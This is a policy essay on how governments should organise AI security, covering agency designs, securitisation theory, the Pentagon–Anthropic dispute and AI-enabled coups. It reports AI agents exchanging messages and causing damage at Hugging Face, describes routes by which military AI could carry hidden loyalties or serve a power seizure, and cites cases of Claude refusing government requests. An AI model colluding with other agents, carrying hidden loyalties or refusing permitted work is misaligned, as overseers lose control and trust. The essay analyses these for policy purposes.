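In 2024 the United States budgeted about 260 times as much for nuclear non-proliferation as for its AI institute. Britain budgeted about 23 times as much for its biological security programmes as for its AI institute. Staff numbers were modest too. In 2025 the British institute had a little over 100 technical staff, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in total.

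These comparisons exaggerate the difference in effort. Nuclear security requires guards, detectors and the removal of dangerous material, and biodefence requires factories and stockpiles, while an AI institute mostly needs specialists and computing time. The NSA's spending on AI tests is secret, and other agencies also do relevant work. A large budget for one danger also doesn't show that another deserves the same. But the figures do show that the civilian bodies that know most about frontier models are too small to manage a national emergency, whatever their formal responsibilities.

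### A single lead agency

When one agency is in charge, companies and foreign governments know whom to call, and the public knows whom to blame. There are also fewer lines of communication that could fail. Eight bodies that must all keep one another informed need 28 lines, but they need only seven if seven of them report to the eighth.

Choosing a lead agency is difficult. The NSA understands cyber attacks and can handle secrets, but it has little experience of hospitals or laboratories, and civilian companies and foreign governments may hesitate to confide in an intelligence agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the models better but lacks the staff and authority to direct an emergency response. Whichever agency leads will also tend to focus on the risks it knows best. For example, the testing process in the June order is built around the NSA, and it covers cyber ability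 but not biology.

### A coordinating council

A council avoids that choice by bringing all the relevant bodies together. The United States already has one for a narrower task, the Committee on National Security Systems, which coordinates the defence of the government's most sensitive networks under a chair from the National Security Council staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* re-established it. The Super Intelligence Force is a temporary council with a wider subject and more senior members.

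One proposal would add a risk council where AI laboratories and intelligence officials meet weekly. Its main value would be that members could compare small warnings. For example, OpenAI saw its agents exchanging messages in May 2026. If another laboratory had seen the same thing, neither would have known without the council that the problem extended beyond one company. At a meeting, intelligence officials might also have added what they knew of similar failures abroad.

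A weekly meeting is too slow for the response itself. OpenAI's agents had done most of their damage at Hugging Face within four days. Companies would also hesitate to describe their failures to competitors, or to officials who might punish them. The Force's reporting system has the same problem, because one of the Force's vice chairs heads a law enforcement commission. American aviation reduces this problem by having pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before the regulator sees anything. Pilots who promptly report an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI council could copy that arrangement for near misses and leave serious harm to the ordinary law.

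Nguyen is more hopeful about cooperation with companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he says he thinks self-regulation can be effective if the government and others with a stake in the technology work with the industry. This is plausible for sharing warnings, since all the companies gain from knowing about a common fault, but less plausible for stopping a profitable model, since one company bears most of the financial loss.

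### Duties spread over existing departments

The third design leaves each danger with the department that already knows the subject, and is closest to what the United States and Britain do now. For example, Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a US Treasury office that shares warnings about cyber threats with banks and coordinates the response to incidents. A new agency would need years to build the same relationships with banks.

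Existing bodies can also act together, without a new institution, when a problem fits their remits. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption. The national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA assessed the discoveries with the companies concerned. On 2 December they issued a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and urged industry to speed up its upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

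This design is weakest at handling loss of control, because no department had that job before AI existed. The table shows how the United States divided the main tasks in December 2026.

| Task | Closest body | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model's cyber abilities before release | NSA | Power to require the test |
| Test whether a model helps with biological weapons | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A role in the June directives, and power to require the test |
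| Receive reports of a loss of control | Super Intelligence Force | A finished system and a federal duty to report |
| Order a company to stop a model | None named in the June directives | A power designed for the purpose |
| Prosecute misuse | Justice Department | A culprit, if the attacker is hidden or abroad |

A combination of these designs looks better than any one of them. Departments can keep responsibility for the dangers they understand, which include most misuse. A council can compare warnings and settle disputes over policy. Loss of control needs a single lead office with staff on duty at all hours, the right to see a company's records, and a minister or cabinet secretary who can order a shutdown on its advice. The office could be quite small, because its main job in the first hours would be to find out what had happened and bring in the bodies that can act. The Super Intelligence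 Force could propose such an office in February, but only Congress could give the office lasting powers over private companies.

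## The costs of treating AI risk as a security matter

An office that can order a company to shut down its AI in an emergency could also give that order when there is no emergency. Critics expect this and other problems if governments treat AI risk as a security matter. They argue that the security label changes how governments behave, often for the worse. They may still accept that AI is a security concern, unlike those who object that a broad definition of security covers every danger.

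### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The process has four steps:

1. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, claims that a danger threatens survival.
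2. That person says what is at stake, usually the state but sometimes a way of life or all of humanity.
3. An audience whose consent matters, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim.
4. The government takes measures it couldn't normally justify, such as ruling by decree or keeping its reasons secret.

Treating an issue as a security matter "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", according to the 1998 book quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, an article on climate policy. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) says the main worry is that extreme measures escape the control of courts and politicians.

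Securitisation theory can't show whether a danger is real. A deadly epidemic and an imaginary plot can both go through all four steps of securitisation, so proof that officials had securitised AI wouldn't refute the case for planning.

### How far this has happened with AI

Some claims about AI and survival concern humanity, and others concern the nation. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a claim about national survival when he wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and other democracies (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

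The table gives a rough judgement of how far each claim had got by late 2026.

| Step | Danger to humanity | Rivalry with China |
|---|---|---|
| Someone claims that survival is at stake | Met, by scientists and company heads | Met, by officials, commissions and company heads |
| What is at stake | Everyone | The United States and its allies |
| The audience accepts the claim | Partly; senior officials still dismiss it | Largely, under presidents of both parties |
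| Exceptional measures follow | Hardly; American tests and the White House accord are voluntary | Partly, through controls on chip exports |

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) found a similar divide in 25 American texts. Scientists and technical groups mostly wrote about a threat to humanity, while the focus of government bodies depended on their jobs. In a national security commission's 2019 report, which mentions China 696 times, militarisation made up 10.7% of the coded themes and regulation 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, militarisation made up 1.6% and regulation 20.3%.

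The researchers chose the texts themselves, and their theme counts measure how officials write rather than what they do. But the study shows that governments can treat AI as dangerous without naming an enemy. The researchers prefer this "risk-based" approach, in which officials manage a lasting danger through ordinary rules. They point out that drug makers and airlines already have to report test results to regulators, and that governments didn't need to declare an emergency to require this.

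### Secrecy and outside checks

Security agencies classify much of what they learn, which keeps it from researchers who might find mistakes. Suppose a safety test has a flaw that any competent team has a 30% chance of spotting. A single team would miss the flaw 70% of the time, but ten teams checking independently would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Real teams share training and assumptions, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still be large.

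Some findings, however, would help attackers if published. A detailed account of how a model helped a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen would help other novices with that step. Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge raise the same problem.

An agency can often publish a result without the details needed to reproduce it. Useful results are already public, including the AI Security Institute's reports on its simulated networks and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. For findings too sensitive to publish, an agency could give outside researchers security clearances. The objection is therefore strongest against blanket secrecy, such as a classified threshold for deciding which models the government reviews.

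### Rivalry and arms control

Officials who describe AI as a contest encourage the race in which each state cuts its testing because it fears the other will do the same. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this as an example of the measures that securitisation can make acceptable. They also cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of most earlier attempts to unite states against dangers to humanity.

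Defenders of the security approach reply that security officials have also negotiated arms control. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 because it judged itself safer without them, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. Selfish measures can protect other countries too. If the United States guards its models to stop China from copying them, it also keeps them from criminals.

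The Biological Weapons Convention is an encouraging but limited precedent. It had no inspections, and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak happened after the Soviet Union had joined. Generals also doubted that biological weapons were useful, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. They have no such doubts about AI. Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel, since states valued nuclear weapons highly and still agreed to limits, but those limits covered missiles and bombers that inspectors could count.

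### Attention to present harms

Talk of catastrophe may also draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the government excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's work when it gave the institute its present name. Other British bodies still deal with bias, but the institute has some of the government's best technical staff.

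American evidence suggests the opposite. A framework issued with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. According to the privacy campaign group EPIC, NSPM-11, which replaced that memorandum, has no such framework (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Its public text also leaves out the 2024 tests for biological and nuclear dangers. A government that wanted faster adoption dropped both the framework and the tests. If the two concerns were competing for attention, one should have gained when the other lost. NSPM-11 bans unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of citizens, as Klare notes, but the ban adds little where the law already permits the surveillance.

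Public opinion also shows little sign of displacement. In online experiments with more than 10,000 people, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured concern, and a legislature's time or an agency's budget is more limited than a person's capacity to worry. Displacement is therefore still a risk inside particular institutions.

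### Buyers as judges

Defence and intelligence agencies buy AI as well as assess it. An official who has promised a new system to a general has a reason to play down its faults. Emil Michael faces this conflict because his job includes both adopting AI for the Pentagon and collecting reports of AI incidents.

A buyer also has reason to be strict, because it suffers when a product fails. A military's own soldiers die if its targeting system mistakes them for the enemy. But this incentive is weaker for failures that mainly hurt other people, such as foreign civilians, or that are unlikely to happen during one official's time in the job, and catastrophic failures often fit both descriptions.

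In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model in ways the company considered unsafe.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputed these facts in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

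#### What each side wanted

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The Pentagon objected to a company setting the terms. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, put the argument well, saying that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war and that a supplier embedded in military systems should not hold a "private veto".

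AFPI is right that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Yet a company that refuses to sell a product for some purpose isn't vetoing that purpose if the buyer can go elsewhere. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. AFPI's argument is stronger once the armed forces depend on a product. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials phone the company for permission to make exceptions, which would be unworkable during a missile attack. Anthropic later denied ever wanting a role in operational decisions.

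#### The designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later retreated from Hegseth's claim, which has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were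 "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth used powers to address supply-chain threats against an American company that had refused a contract term, and he did so without a prior hearing. This is the most exceptional measure the United States has taken on AI, and it was unrelated to preventing an AI catastrophe.

#### The courts

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and won only one of the cases. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

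| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Whether an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Whether "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's motive | Relevant, and the record showed no intent to sabotage | Irrelevant to whether it was a risk |
| The government's motive | To punish the company for its criticism | To exclude a supplier that refused an essential term |
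| Control over Claude | Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | Anthropic could train restrictions into a model |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The appeals court found that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, even if the company means well, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges feared that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They cited cases of Claude refusing government requests. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage,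 not for a domestic company that is open about its restrictions.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would grant it, based on a small sample of three earlier reversals (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Michael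 told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

#### What the dispute shows about the objections

The case supports the objection about secrecy. Anthropic saw the documents behind the California designation only after it sued. The only statement of reasons in them was a four-page memo, and the government then backed away from the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the Pentagon was using it. Without a lawsuit, nobody outside the government could have checked that claim.

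The evidence on whether military buyers are lenient about safety is mixed. The Pentagon pressed a developer to allow uses that the developer thought unsafe. But it had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a security clearance, and it had each new Claude model tested before use. The appeals court's concern that a system could fail in combat is also about safety.

Seventeen former security officials warned the appeals court that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The ruling's logic could also apply to a model trained to refuse help with biological weapons, since that training restricts what the model does. The Pentagon has shown no wish to remove such a safeguard, but a developer would have to rely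 on the Pentagon's restraint.

Warnings about catastrophe can also backfire on the people who make them. A company that calls its product a threat to the world gives the state a reason to take control of that product. A Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of AI in support of the Pentagon (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

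### How AI could help a small group take power

A leader who wants to overthrow a constitution needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out illegal orders, and they may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and legislators were able to meet and vote the decree down within hours.

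AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. If an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 20% chance of blocking it, the order gets through about 11% of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the officers, the order gets through 64% of the time. Real officers' decisions aren't independent, because they watch what their colleagues do, but replacing them still removes chances for someone to refuse.

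Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to such a seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who helps build military AI could give it a hidden loyalty that stays dormant until the coup. Or a few people at a company or agency could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than their opponents.

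The same tools could help a group keep power. AI could read everyone's messages, which a secret police force can't do, and pick out the few people starting to organise. A government that gets its income and its soldiers from machines would also need its citizens' taxes and consent less.

No government has fallen this way, and AI in 2026 can't run an army by itself. The danger depends on AI becoming more capable and on how far armed forces come to rely on it. But checks are easier to introduce before armed forces rely on AI than afterward, when the people who would have to agree to those checks may already hold the power they would limit.

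#### Safeguard and instrument

Security institutions can help prevent such a takeover. Counter-intelligence officers know how to look for a tampered system or an employee with hidden loyalties, and they can help companies protect their models from theft. Police and soldiers may have to defend a parliament.

These institutions could also carry out the takeover, since they already have weapons, surveillance powers and legal secrecy. Emergency powers over AI would add to these powers. A minister who can shut down a dangerous model could also shut down one that journalists or the opposition rely on. Wæver himself warned that states may use securitisation to expand their power without good reason, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note.

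Anthropic's two restrictions cover two things a group seizing power would want: the means to watch the population, and force that doesn't depend on soldiers' consent. But a contract is a weak defence. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, a future chief executive could drop the restrictions, and a rival could sell a model without them. Company leaders might also seek power themselves. Laws that bind both companies and governments would be a stronger defence if someone independent can enforce them.

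#### Proposed checks

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure nobody controls enough of it to seize power alone. They also propose sharing access to the most capable systems among several independent bodies, so that the executive does not outmatch legislators and courts.

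Buying from several suppliers is the easiest measure to adopt, because armed forces already dislike depending on one. Training models to refuse unlawful orders is harder. A model may lack the facts to tell whether an order is lawful, and it might wrongly refuse a lawful one in battle, as the appeals court feared. Armed forces could start with orders that are almost never lawful, such as using force to stop a legislature from meeting. Sharing access widely increases the risk of theft or misuse with each added user.

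### Civilian and mixed models

Governments can use security agencies to help manage a dangerous technology without putting them in charge, as the United States does with nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the commission because the two jobs conflicted. A civilian regulator now licenses reactors and publishes incident reports, while other officials manage nuclear weapons. The regulator still uses intelligence to decide what kind of attack a power station must be able to withstand, and keeps those details secret.

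Public health has a similar division. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the FBI looked for the sender while health officials traced and treated people who might have inhaled spores. Doctors report diseases to health departments, and patients talk to doctors partly because doctors aren't the police. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. After this became known, many parents lost trust in vaccines, and militants attacked health workers.

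Neither nuclear regulation nor outbreak reporting is a perfect model for AI. Reactors are harder to copy than AI systems, and their designs change slowly enough for a regulator to keep up. Hospitals also have less to gain from hiding an outbreak than an AI company has from hiding a fault from its competitors. A civil regulator for AI would need staff who can understand companies' records and the legal powers to obtain them.

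The table sets out how each side would divide the work. It simplifies, since few people take the same side on every task.

| Task | If security agencies lead | If civil bodies lead |
|---|---|---|
| Watch foreign military AI | Security agencies | Security agencies |
| Test models for nuclear weapons knowledge | Security agencies | Security agencies, with a summary for the regulator |
| Test models for biological and cyber dangers | Security agencies | A civil institute with some cleared staff |
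| Protect models from theft | Security agencies set the rules | Security agencies advise and the regulator enforces |
| Receive incident reports | Security agencies | The regulator, which passes on signs of an attack |
| Order an emergency shutdown | National security leaders | A minister acting under civil emergency law |
| Check the armed forces' own AI | The armed forces | Independent inspectors who report to the legislature |

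Both sides would leave the first two tasks to security agencies, because only those agencies have the secret information the tasks require. The case for putting a civilian agency in charge is strongest for incident reporting, because reporting depends on trust and most incidents so far were not caused by an adversary.

A minister with a duty officer can order an emergency shutdown as fast as national security leaders can, so the need for speed is not a reason to give them the power. Any shutdown order, whoever gives it, should expire within days unless a court or the legislature renews it.
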